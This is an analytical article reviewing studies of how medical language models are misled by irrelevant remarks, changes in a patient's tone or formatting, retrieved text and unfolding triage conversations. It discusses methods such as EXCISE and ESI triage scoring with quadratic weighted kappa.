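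In one example, a drowsy 46-year-old man arrives at an emergency department smelling of alcohol. He has slurred speech, an unsteady walk, weak reflexes and a blood alcohol level of 0.04%. The question lists four possible causes: low blood sugar, alcohol, cannabis and benzodiazepines, which are sedatives. Benzodiazepines are the best answer because his alcohol level is low for someone so drowsy. An irrelevant sentence added to the question says that his aunt has a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o cited the candy as evidence and chose low blood sugar.

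This mistake would probably not hurt anyone, because emergency staff routinely check a confused patient's blood sugar, and the test takes a minute.

In another example, a six-year-old boy has painful urination and cloudy, red urine, and the task is to identify the type of virus responsible. The added sentence is a joke about a mystery novel with a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o's response called the joke a "hint", noted that the virus it pointed to does not usually cause urinary infections, and followed the hint anyway. Treating a stray detail as a clue is a reasonable strategy in an examination, because question writers seldom include a detail for no reason. A model trained on many examination questions may have learned to do the same, but it might treat a real patient's small talk differently.

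Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 17.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of remark. Proprietary models lost a little under 4 points on average, general open models nearly 11, and open models with additional medical training 9 to 10. Ability probably explains the gap better than ownership does, since models that scored higher on the original questions also lost less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which were among the strongest models of early 2025, lost the least accuracy. Medical training had no consistent effect. Of two medical models built from the same small Llama model, one lost less accuracy than the original and the other did not.

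Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference, perhaps partly because they did not treat the remarks as irrelevant. In the candy example, GPT-4o used the remark as evidence.

### Distractors selected to be hard

The remarks in MedDistractQA vary in how tempting they are. In October 2026 Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, published a harder set called MedQA-TD, for "targeted distractors". For each wrong option, an open model called GPT-OSS-120B wrote eight candidate remarks of each type, and it kept only those that pointed to the intended option and not to the correct one. It then answered the question with each remaining remark in place. The researchers kept the remark c that produced the largest value of

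p_o(c) − p_g(c),

where p_o is the log probability of a wrong option o and p_g that of the correct option g. With three wrong options per question, the chosen remark was the most misleading of up to 24. Two doctoral students in epidemiology checked 100 of the resulting questions and judged that none of the remarks changed the correct answer.

Nine open models lost 19 to 32 points on each type of remark, although none of them had been used to choose the remarks. The same models lost about 7 to 13 points on MedDistractQA. The larger losses show how much damage one well-chosen sentence can do, but they do not estimate the effect of ordinary conversation. Longer reasoning helped somewhat. Qwen3-8B fell from 63.4% to 33.7% when it answered directly and from 77.5% to 57.0% when it reasoned first.

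The added remarks could also help. Four models' accuracy rose from about 65% with no remark to 78.5% with remarks that pointed to the correct option. An ordinary test score could therefore hide the problem.

In one of the new questions, the correct answer is "smudge cells", which are damaged white blood cells seen in some leukaemias. The irrelevant remark is that the aunt's parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers, and Llama-3.1-8B answers "teardrop cells". When the model reasons step by step, it calls the parrot a red herring but still uses it as a clue. A model may therefore identify an irrelevant sentence without ignoring it, and a doctor who read "red herring" in the explanation would be wrongly reassured.

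### How EXCISE finds the sentence to block

Hong and colleagues also propose a remedy called EXCISE. As a language model processes each word, it draws on earlier words to varying degrees through a mechanism called attention. EXCISE reduces or removes the model's attention to one sentence, so that it answers almost as if the sentence were absent. When the researchers identified the distractor in advance, blocking it brought accuracy close to normal. In practice nobody marks the distractor, so EXCISE applies two tests.

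**Which sentence moves the answer most?** Let m be the margin between the model's raw scores for its first and second choices. The method blocks each sentence i in turn and calculates the new margin mᵢ between the same two options. The influence of the sentence is

aᵢ = m − mᵢ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "teardrop cells" leads "smudge cells" by a margin of 1. Blocking the parrot puts "smudge cells" ahead by 2, so the margin becomes −2 and the parrot's influence is 1 − (−2) = 3. If blocking the patient's blood count raises the margin to 1.5, the count's influence is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The parrot has the greater influence, so it becomes the candidate for blocking. ContextCite, the attribution method in MedPAIR, worked about as well at this step in two of the models but needed 3.3 times as many model runs.

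**Does that sentence fit the rest of the case?** This second test is necessary because the most influential sentence is often the key clinical finding. EXCISE runs the model on the sentence alone and on the rest of the case alone, and compares the two internal representations. Let cᵢ be their similarity after the method has removed what nearly all sentences have in common. The mismatch is

dᵢ = (average similarity of the other sentences − cᵢ) / their standard deviation.

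If the other sentences have an average similarity of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the parrot sentence has a similarity of 0.10, its mismatch is 2. EXCISE blocks a sentence only if its mismatch exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set for each model using separate questions. The threshold was 1 in the parrot example.

The second test works because the models' internal representations usually showed the distractor as out of place, even when it changed their answers. Among questions where adding a distractor turned a right answer wrong, the distractor was the worst-fitting sentence in 78% to 93% of cases. In questions without a distractor, the most influential sentence was the worst-fitting one in only 12% to 13% of cases, slightly below chance.

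| Model | No distractor | No distractor, with EXCISE | MedQA-TD | MedQA-TD, with EXCISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4% | 61.7% | 33.7% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7% | 59.6% | 40.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3-Meerkat-8B | 63.0% | 61.5% | 37.7% | 59.2% |

EXCISE recovered 16.7 to 22.8 points of accuracy on MedQA-TD but lowered accuracy on clean questions by 1.5 to 2.1 points. An instruction to ignore irrelevant text lowered accuracy on MedQA-TD by at most half a point.

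The trade-off is worthwhile only if distractors are common enough. By these figures, EXCISE raises overall accuracy if more than about 7% of cases (11% for Llama-3.1-8B) contain a remark as harmful as those in MedQA-TD. For the milder remarks in MedDistractQA, the threshold is 13% to 30%. Nobody seems to have measured how often real histories contain such remarks. Doctors leave most of them out of their notes, but software that drafts notes from a recorded consultation may keep more.

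Although EXCISE reduced accuracy only slightly on average, it still blocked a sentence in 19% to 30% of clean questions. Usually this did not change whether the answer was right, but in a patient's record the blocked sentence might mention a drug allergy. Without the second test, the method would have lowered accuracy on clean questions by 8 to 10 points, because it would often have blocked a finding the model needed.

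EXCISE would probably not have helped the woman with chest pain. Moving a wardrobe fits naturally into a story about chest pain, unlike a parrot in a case about a blood disorder, so the second test might not filter it out. That test was weaker on the bystander remarks in MedQA-TD, perhaps because a relative's illness resembles a patient's own history. The method also needs a list of answer options and access to the model's internal workings, so a hospital that pays for a proprietary model over the internet could not use it.

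### Textbook passages and old reports as distractors

Many medical systems try to improve their answers by searching for relevant documents and adding them to the prompt, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. When Vishwanath and colleagues added passages from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, to the MedQA questions, most models lost accuracy. The changes ranged from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. A passage's search ranking made no significant difference.

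The textbook passages were accurate, so these losses came from correct information that the model did not need or could not use well. Models that lost more from the added remarks also tended to lose more from the textbook passages, but the relationship was weak. The result does not show that retrieval is harmful in general, because a model may already know the facts relevant to an examination question, whereas a doctor might use retrieval to find a new guideline.

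Retrieved text can also come from the patient's own record. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a chest X-ray was normal and gave them up to five invented reports on unrelated examinations, such as a knee X-ray or a brain scan. With five reports, the score of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 79% to 66%, and that of MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google, fell from 85% to 71%. The unrelated reports seem a minor problem for GPT-5, which fell only from 86% to 84%, and Gemini 3 Pro, which fell from 86% to 85%.

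The models did much worse when the text was relevant but wrong. When each X-ray was paired with text from a patient who had the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%. There was some reason to rely on the text, since GPT-5 scored 83% from the text alone and 67% from the image alone. But hospitals sometimes file a report under the wrong patient, and a model that follows the text will then miss what the image shows. Someone would have to look at the image independently to catch the error.

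The wording of a question can change a model's answer even when the documents stay the same. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same trial abstracts and asked about a treatment in positive or negative terms, for example whether it was safe or dangerous. Two answers to the same positive question reached the same conclusion 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% when one question was positive and the other negative. The change in framing lowered agreement, but most of the inconsistency occurred without it.

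### Nine changes to a patient's message

A patient who writes to a clinic may be anxious, make typing errors or leave caps lock on. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such differences change a model's advice. The messages came from a set of synthetic cancer cases with patient questions and from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. The researchers removed cases involving sex-specific conditions, such as prostate cancer.

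They then changed each message in nine ways. They used a small model, Llama-3-8B, for four of the changes, which swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "kind of" and "maybe", or made the language more colourful with words like "wow" and "really". They used simple computer rules for the other five, which added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put the whole text in lower case or capitals.

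Four GPT-4-era models replied to every version. The researchers checked each reply for three kinds of advice: to care for oneself at home, to visit a clinician, and to use a medical resource such as a test or referral. They also repeated the original messages to measure how much the models' answers varied when the message stayed the same, and subtracted that variation. The table gives the remaining effect in percentage points. The last two columns use clinicians' answers to determine which changes were wrong.

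| Change to the message | Self-care advice changed | Visit advice changed | Resource advice changed | Self-care wrongly advised | Visit wrongly not advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
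| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

Colourful language had the largest effect on all three kinds of advice. The effect of formatting changes is harder to excuse. Extra spaces carry no information about an illness, yet they changed the self-care advice by 6.4 points more than repetition did. Someone who writes to a chatbot from home and reads that self-care is enough may never see a clinician who could correct the advice.

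Wrong recommendations to reduce care became more common, but overall accuracy did not change, so other errors must have become less common. A clinic that monitored only overall accuracy would not notice that more patients who needed care were being told to stay at home.

The models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients after the researchers inserted extra spaces. Across most of the nine changes, the models were more likely to alter their advice about a visit when the patient was a woman, and more likely to wrongly stop recommending a visit. Self-care advice varied more for men, but the models more often wrongly told women to manage at home. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender each model inferred.

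Part of the gap may arise because the women and men in the two datasets had different complaints, and a model might be less stable on some complaints than on others. Swapping the gender within the same message avoids this problem, and it did change the advice. Some of those changes could have been reasonable, because even after sex-specific diseases are removed, the probability of many other diseases differs between women and men. However, the increase in wrong self-care advice suggests that many of the changes were not reasonable.

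Another weakness is that Llama-3-8B both rewrote some of the messages and classified the replies. The researchers checked samples by hand, but a small model may misread another model's hedged advice.

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested seven of the changes on 1,333 examination and dermatology cases, some of which a simulated patient described in conversation. Accuracy fell by practically the same amount in both formats, about 7 points on average in conversation and 7.5 points on the ordinary written cases, although they describe the problem as worse in conversation.

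### Whether clinicians are swayed by the same changes

Clinicians might also respond to a patient's tone or gender. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 versions of 200 cases. For each version, four models and three human readers answered questions about self-care, visits and resources. The paper calls the readers clinicians, but they were medical students, 36 in total, all from the US, and their agreement with one another was modest.

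The study concludes that gender and style swayed the models more than the students. This conclusion relies on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the altered one, but also depends on how varied the answers are. For example, a model that recommends self-care in 2 of 100 cases and never changes its answer would have mutual information of about 0.10. Students who recommend self-care in half the cases and change their answer in one case out of five would score about 0.19, so they would look more stable than the model.

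The models in the study almost never recommended self-care and almost always recommended a test or referral. Their low scores may reflect this uniformity as much as any sensitivity to gender or style. The uniformity is a separate problem, since it would send many people to clinics unnecessarily.

MedPerturb also tested a change that affected the students more than the models. For 100 of the cases, GPT-4 played both doctor and patient, then summarised the conversation. When the students read the summaries instead of the original cases, they recommended self-care over 30% more and tests or referrals 20% less. The models' recommendations hardly changed. The simulated patient answered only what the simulated doctor asked, so the summaries may have lacked important findings. If so, the students responded sensibly to what they read. A real doctor who relies on such a summary could send a patient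 home because the software did not ask an important question.

A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, with ten qualified physicians who had 12 years of experience on average. Three physicians read each version of a case, and none saw the same case twice. The study treated the majority's advice on the original version as the correct answer. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched this answer 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians (90.5%). Changes to gender and tone affected the models' advice more than the physicians'.

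Most strikingly, GPT-4o's score dropped 10 points when the patient used more colourful language. The rewriting was mild, often just adding "really" or "very". However, the tone changes applied only to messages written in a patient's voice, while the original score also covers examination cases, so part of the drop may come from comparing different sets of cases.

A second analysis matched the cases properly and kept only those in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the rewrite. Averaged over the changes, the better models lost little accuracy (about 3.5 points for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, and 1.3 for MedGemma-27B), while Qwen2.5-32B lost 13 points. The physicians' accuracy changed by less than a point, as expected, since the researchers had selected cases in which the physicians' majority advice was stable.

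These models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites tended to increase these recommendations. *The Medium is the Message* counted only reductions in care, so its earlier findings are compatible with this increase. The same change of tone could lead one patient to make an unnecessary clinic visit and another to stay home when they needed care.

### When the patient's tone carries information

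A patient's tone can be clinically relevant. A patient who describes "the worst headache of my life" may have bleeding around the brain, and the strong language is one of the reasons to suspect it. Hesitation can matter too, because a patient who is unsure when a pain began has given the doctor a less reliable history. A model that gives different advice in such cases may be responding correctly. *Sense and Sensitivity* addresses this objection only in part because, as the paper acknowledges, physicians can give the same yes-or-no advice about two messages that are not clinically equivalent.

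A model's diagnosis can change when a case is retold in a different voice. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in a clinical voice, in the voice of someone under financial strain, and in a voice shaped by family and tradition. In one case, a patient with a form of dementia has no hallucinations in the clinical version and denies seeing phantoms or spirits in the third. Eight of 11 models chose the correct disease when given the clinical version, but when given the third, 8 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. Most of the models seem to have reacted to the mention of spirits and missed the denial.

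Across 12 open models, accuracy fell from 63.5% in the clinical voice to 54.6% and 53.1% in the other two. Voice may not be the only cause, because the retellings were more than twice as long and often contained new details, such as a home remedy. In the 84 cases where the retelling happened to include the complete original text, accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than in the clinical voice, so missing information does not explain the whole drop.

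Telling the models to ignore the patient's manner of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. Having the same model first rewrite the account as a clinical case and then answer from the rewritten version halved it. But the rewriting sometimes invented plausible details, so a clinician would have to check the rewritten history against what the patient said. Rewriting also does not reliably protect against distractors. When Hong and colleagues tried a similar method on MedQA-TD, it produced almost no improvement where the rewritten case still contained the distractor.

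Results on stronger models are mixed. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) scored models on how fully and concisely they extracted clinical facts from a patient's account. Redundant text lowered GPT-5's score by only 2%, but emotional language lowered it by 39% and raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 40%. Each test had 40 cases and the score rewards brevity, so these swings need not mean that the advice became much better or worse. In the same paper's test of whether models could judge clinical priority, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other large models each reversed only about 5% of their correct judgments. In *Green Shielding* (2026), an anxious sentence or a first-person retelling affected GPT-4.1-mini less than changes to the content or format of the question.

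### A trip to Nigeria

The remarks in MedDistractQA are artificial, and real patients seldom make similar ones. The examination format may also exaggerate their effect, because it includes the diagnosis that the remark suggests in a short list of options, whereas a doctor who asks a model an open question provides no such list. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that each additional plausible wrong option lowered accuracy even without a misleading remark, including in GPT-5.2.

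A more realistic test uses details that a doctor might well write down. In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI* (2026), Nadkarni and Omar wrote cases with one most probable diagnosis, then added a single detail that suggested a rarer one. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had fever, cough and muscle pain for five days, and the expected answer is an ordinary respiratory infection. The second version adds that he returned from Nigeria about a week earlier, which suggests malaria.

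The researchers compared 22 models with 47 doctors, trainees and medical students on 21 such cases. With the added detail, the share of human answers that named the rarer diagnosis rose from 2.0% to 27.8%. For Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models in mid-2026, it rose from 0.1% to 59.4%. The less capable models did even worse. So a detail that plausibly belongs to the case can sway strong models, even though they hardly react to an old knee X-ray. The models might have done better with extended reasoning, which the researchers had switched off.

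An instruction helped here, unlike in the earlier experiments. On the full set of 100 cases, the researchers told the models to prioritize common causes and not to base the diagnosis on a vivid detail unless it changed the probabilities. The three strongest models then chose the rarer diagnosis in 25.6% of cases with the added detail, down from 50.7%. When the researchers instead told them to avoid missing serious diseases, the figure rose to 73.5%. The models' answers evidently depended on whether the instruction led them to look for the most likely disease or the most dangerous one.

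The second aim often matters more for the patient. Malaria can kill within days, so a fever one week after a stay in Nigeria justifies a blood test even if a common virus is more likely. A doctor who saw "malaria" at the top of the model's list would probably order that test. The instruction that improved the models' scores could make them less likely to mention malaria, and if the doctor had not thought of it either, the patient might go home untested.

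## Emergency triage when evidence arrives during a conversation

The distractor experiments gave the model the whole case at once, but a triage nurse, who decides how soon each emergency patient should see a doctor, hears it one answer at a time. The man with a fever might mention Nigeria only when the nurse asks about travel, and a model that had already suggested a low priority would then have to revise it.

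### Five levels of urgency and a way to score them

Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). The nurse works through four questions, worded here roughly as Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked them of language models in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*.

1. Does the patient need an immediate life-saving intervention, such as help with breathing? If so, the level is 1.
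2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
3. How many kinds of resources will the patient need? Blood and urine tests together count as one, and so does an ECG or a specialist consultation. A patient who needs none is at level 5, and a patient who needs one is at level 4.
4. If the patient needs two or more, are the vital signs in a danger zone? For an adult this means a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or oxygen saturation below 92%. If so, the level is 2, and otherwise it is 3.

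The woman with chest tightness belongs at level 2, because a possible heart attack is a high-risk situation. A nurse who thought the woman had strained a muscle moving the wardrobe might expect her to need only an ECG and put her at level 4. This error is called under-triage, and it could leave her waiting for hours while heart muscle died. Over-triage is the opposite error, such as putting a man with a sprained ankle at level 2. This does little harm to him beyond perhaps some unnecessary tests, but he takes a bed and a doctor's time from somebody who may need them more.

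Srirag and colleagues score agreement on these levels with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − D_observed / D_chance.

D_observed is the sum, over all patients, of the squared difference between the model's level and the correct level. D_chance is the expected sum if the model's levels were randomly shuffled among the patients. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

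Suppose there are ten patients, two at each level, and a model places nine of them correctly. If it puts the tenth, a level 1 patient, at level 2, D_observed is 1, D_chance is 37 and QWK is 0.97. If it puts that patient at level 5, D_observed is 16, D_chance is 40 and QWK falls to 0.60, although accuracy is 90% in both cases. A model that put everybody at level 3 would score 0. QWK doesn't account for the direction of an error, so moving a patient from level 1 to level 3 is penalized as much as the reverse, even though it is far more likely to kill someone.

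### Complete records and unfolding conversations

Srirag and colleagues took 425 records from the emergency department of a Boston hospital, spread almost evenly over the five triage levels. They first gave six models each complete record, with the complaint, symptoms and vital signs. They then used language models to turn the records into nurse-patient conversations of about 20 turns. The six models saw the first four turns, in which the patient explains what is wrong (the chief complaint), and then longer and longer portions. They had to assign a level at five points, the last at the end of the conversation. Two experienced emergency clinicians also wrote 50 conversations by hand as a check on the simulated ones.

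The table shows the QWK scores. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the models chose when to decide.

| Model | Complete record | First four turns, simulated | Whole conversation, simulated | Whole conversation, clinician-written | Model chooses when to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.507 | 0.215 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.544 | 0.195 |
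| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.629 | 0.295 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.580 | 0.009 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.614 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.481 | 0.280 |

No model reached 0.50 at any point in the simulated conversations. Receiving the rest of the conversation didn't clearly help any model, and it made the two Qwen models worse.

The models put most patients at levels 2 and 3. They under-triaged level 1 patients at every point and over-triaged many of the less urgent ones. Staff would usually notice that a patient was unconscious or struggling to breathe, so they would catch many of the level 1 errors. Crowding at levels 2 and 3 is harder to notice. If a man with a sprained ankle and a woman with chest tightness are both at level 2, she has no priority over him. A second model would be a poor check on the first, because the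 six models agreed much more with one another (average QWK about 0.7) than with the correct levels.

The results on the clinician-written conversations are less alarming. Srirag and colleagues write that every model did worse on both sets of conversations than on complete records, but Gemma-4-31B scored 0.629 on the full clinician-written conversations, the same as on the records, and Qwen-3.5-9B scored slightly higher than it had on the records. The clinician-written set covered different patients and was small (some of the charts count 40 conversations instead of 50), so Gemma's true score could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.37 to 0.83. Still, part of the drop on the simulated conversations may come from how they were simulated. In both sets, performance did not improve as the conversation continued.

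### When models and clinicians choose to decide

In a separate experiment, the models could assign a triage level at each point in a simulated conversation or wait to hear more. Three clinicians did the same for 50 of the conversations. They scored 0.929, 0.943 and 0.887, although the paper's abstract gives the highest as 0.929. The best model scored 0.295, and the two smallest did about as well as they would have by assigning every patient the same level. The models made most of their decisions in the first half of the conversation, while the clinicians tended to wait longer.

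Willingness to wait can't explain the whole gap, because the models also did badly when given the whole conversation. Gemma-4-31B's score of 0.295 is also oddly low, since its lowest score in the main test was 0.457. These 50 conversations may have been unusually hard for the models, or the option to wait may have made them perform worse.

The clinicians' scores are surprisingly high given that their experience in emergency departments was two years, one year and three months. For comparison, *Aspects of triage for infants* cites a five-site study in which inter-rater reliability for ESI levels was 0.77, though those patients were children. The simulation started from a record with a known level, and if that level influenced the dialogue, the conversations may point to it more clearly than a real patient would. The clinicians' task would then be easier than real triage, and the models' low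 scores would be harder to excuse.

### Whether the opening complaint decides the level

To find out what the models relied on, Srirag and colleagues altered the simulated conversations by deleting the opening complaint, moving it to the end, shuffling the turns, or deleting parts of the later conversation.

Deleting the complaint lowered QWK by 0.03 to 0.21 at the first decision point. By the end of the conversation, the loss was 0.01 to 0.09 and statistically clear in only three of the six models. Deleting the first half of the later conversation changed the final scores by about 0.01 at most. Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint and that later turns hardly matter.

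The chief complaint does seem to matter more than any other part of the conversation, but the conclusion is somewhat too strong. The tests measure changes in agreement, which can stay the same even when many labels change, if some move towards the correct level and others move away from it. Conversations also contain repetition. When the researchers hid the first four turns, all six models could still roughly reconstruct the chief complaint from the rest. Deleting a passage therefore removes less information than it seems to, and ContextCite has the same problem.

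The models seem to rely on the complaint wherever it appears, which does not quite fit the idea of anchoring on early information either. When the complaint came last, the final scores were about the same as before, and shuffling all the turns made no clear difference by the end. The models also received a fresh prompt at each point, so they could not anchor on their own earlier estimates, which is a separate risk when a model follows a patient in intensive care. These tests suggest that a triage tool would not gain much by waiting to give the model the whole interview at the end, as it might if early position were the problem.

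Relying partly on the complaint is also correct. The first two ESI questions depend mainly on the complaint and the first vital signs, so a nurse can often identify the most urgent patients early in the interview.

The order of information had a larger effect on older models. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models from the Llama 2 family on the records of 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis or pancreatitis. The models received the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging in every possible order. For one model, the order alone changed accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 percentage points. Its accuracy on pancreatitis was also 21.6 points higher when it received only the patient's history and laboratory results than when it received everything. These models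 often could not tell whether a laboratory value was above or below its normal range, so the results are weak evidence about current models. They did show early on that relevant information can distract a model too.

### Warning signs that models find but do not use

The models might fail to improve because they overlook what the patient says later. Srirag and colleagues tested this by asking Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to list warning signs in the later turns. The two models agreed on an average of 3.8 signs for level 1 patients and 1.8 for level 5 patients in the simulated conversations, and 5.0 and 0.8 in the clinician-written ones. No clinician checked these lists, but the models evidently identify more warning signs in sicker patients when asked to.

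The researchers then measured how much probability the models gave to the correct level. They used surprisal, which is

S = −ln p(correct level),

so a lower value is better. On the simulated conversations it rose from the first point to the last in all four open models. For Qwen-3.5-9B it went from 2.22 to 2.96, which means that a typical probability for the correct level fell from about 11% to 5%. Guessing at random among five levels would give 20%.

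The paper concludes from this that models extract the evidence but do not integrate it into their decision. This is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from different models. Claude and GPT-5.5 listed the warning signs, while the surprisal figures come from the Gemma and Qwen models. Surprisal can also rise without any label changing, if a model becomes more certain of levels that were already wrong. A nurse who saw only the suggested level would not notice this change. If the software also displayed the model's confidence, the nurse would see it grow during the interview, which would make a wrong suggestion harder to question.

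More specifically, the models may misjudge which warning signs are relevant. The list of warning signs includes chronic conditions, such as insulin-treated diabetes. Diabetes should raise concern about the woman with chest tightness, but it has little bearing on the urgency of a sprained ankle. A model that moved a patient up a level for any warning sign would push less urgent patients towards levels 2 and 3, as these models did. The less urgent patients in the clinician-written conversations had fewer such signs, and the models scored better there. Srirag and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

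A hospital can use ordinary software for part of the integration. The last ESI question compares three vital signs with fixed limits, so software can make that comparison and raise the urgency level regardless of what the model suggests. This check would miss a heart attack in a patient with normal vital signs, so the nurse would still have to ask about diabetes and judge what the answer means.

### Extended reasoning and the nurse's label

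Srirag and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the main runs. When they switched it on in separate runs, most scores fell. Claude's score on whole simulated conversations dropped from 0.346 to 0.289. On clinician-written conversations, reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score after four turns from 0.522 to 0.692, but its score at the end of the conversation was 0.405, lower than without reasoning.

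The labels are another weakness. In this hospital's data, the triage nurse assigns the ESI level at arrival, as *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes. The nurse could see whether the patient was pale or sweating, which may not appear in the record. Nurses also make mistakes. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million emergency visits at 21 US hospitals and estimated that a third involved mistriage. Nurses identified only 66% of critically ill patients. A model that disagrees with the nurse's label is therefore sometimes right. What happened to the patient afterwards, such as admission to intensive care, would be a better standard, as it was in the study of heart attack testing.

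Poor labels cannot explain the drop from records to conversations, however, because both tests used the same labels. The records also had the advantage that the nurse had already decided what was worth writing down. Members of the public in the randomized study described by Sivanathan and colleagues gave the models no such help.

### A model that did better than physicians at triage

A language model has done better than doctors when given finished records from real patients. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, with two physicians on 76 patients from the Boston hospital that also supplied the records for the other triage and abdominal studies. The model and the physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages. Two other physicians, who did not know who had written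 each list, judged whether it contained the correct diagnosis or something very close. The table gives the share of lists that met this standard.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when there was least information. By admission, the first physician had nearly caught up.

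These results are compatible with the poor scores on conversations, because o1 never had to follow an interview. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the triage information included the nurse's note, a presumptive diagnosis and the urgency level the nurse had assigned. The notes from later stages included the treating doctors' reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from reading their conclusions. The two physicians in the comparison had the same notes, so this does not explain the model's lead.

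The study also provides little evidence on whether a model would send the wrong person home. The hospital had admitted all of the patients, so the sample left out people with minor complaints and people the emergency department discharged by mistake. Naming the right disease is also a different task from deciding who goes first, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often concern urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning, similarly called the press release too optimistic for claiming that the model had beaten doctors at emergency room decisions.

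In triage, the most important thing about a list of possible diagnoses is that it includes the ones that are dangerous to miss. Brodeur and colleagues tested this on 18 teaching cases, using only the information available at triage. An early version of o1 included a median of 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly more than physicians or the older GPT-4.

In another experiment, they asked the early version of o1 to estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test result, in five cases that 553 clinicians had already answered. In the case about poor blood flow to the heart, the model's estimates after the test were much better than the clinicians'. So a model can update well on one clearly stated finding. The difficulty in the triage conversations may be recognising which of many remarks should change the estimate.

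### Complete and incomplete information at Mass General Brigham

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, appears to reach the opposite conclusion about early decisions. The study tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 published teaching cases. The models received each case in stages, selecting first the possible diagnoses and later the tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment. According to the hospital group Mass General Brigham's announcement, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model failed more than 80% of the time on the list of possible diagnoses, but got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once it had all the information.

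The 80% figure depends heavily on the scoring. An answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will fail 80% of such questions. In the study's own regression, average accuracy was only 21 percentage points lower for lists of possible diagnoses than for final diagnoses, presumably because that measure gives credit for partly correct answers. Brodeur and colleagues gave full credit to any list that contained the right diagnosis, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies.

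The models might still be weaker when information is incomplete, but choosing several diagnoses is also harder than choosing one, and the study can't separate the two effects. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off and did not include any physicians for comparison. Marc Succi, the senior researcher, nevertheless told Medical Economics in *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) that models cannot reason with limited information as a doctor can. The Boston emergency study did compare a model with physicians, and the model did better.

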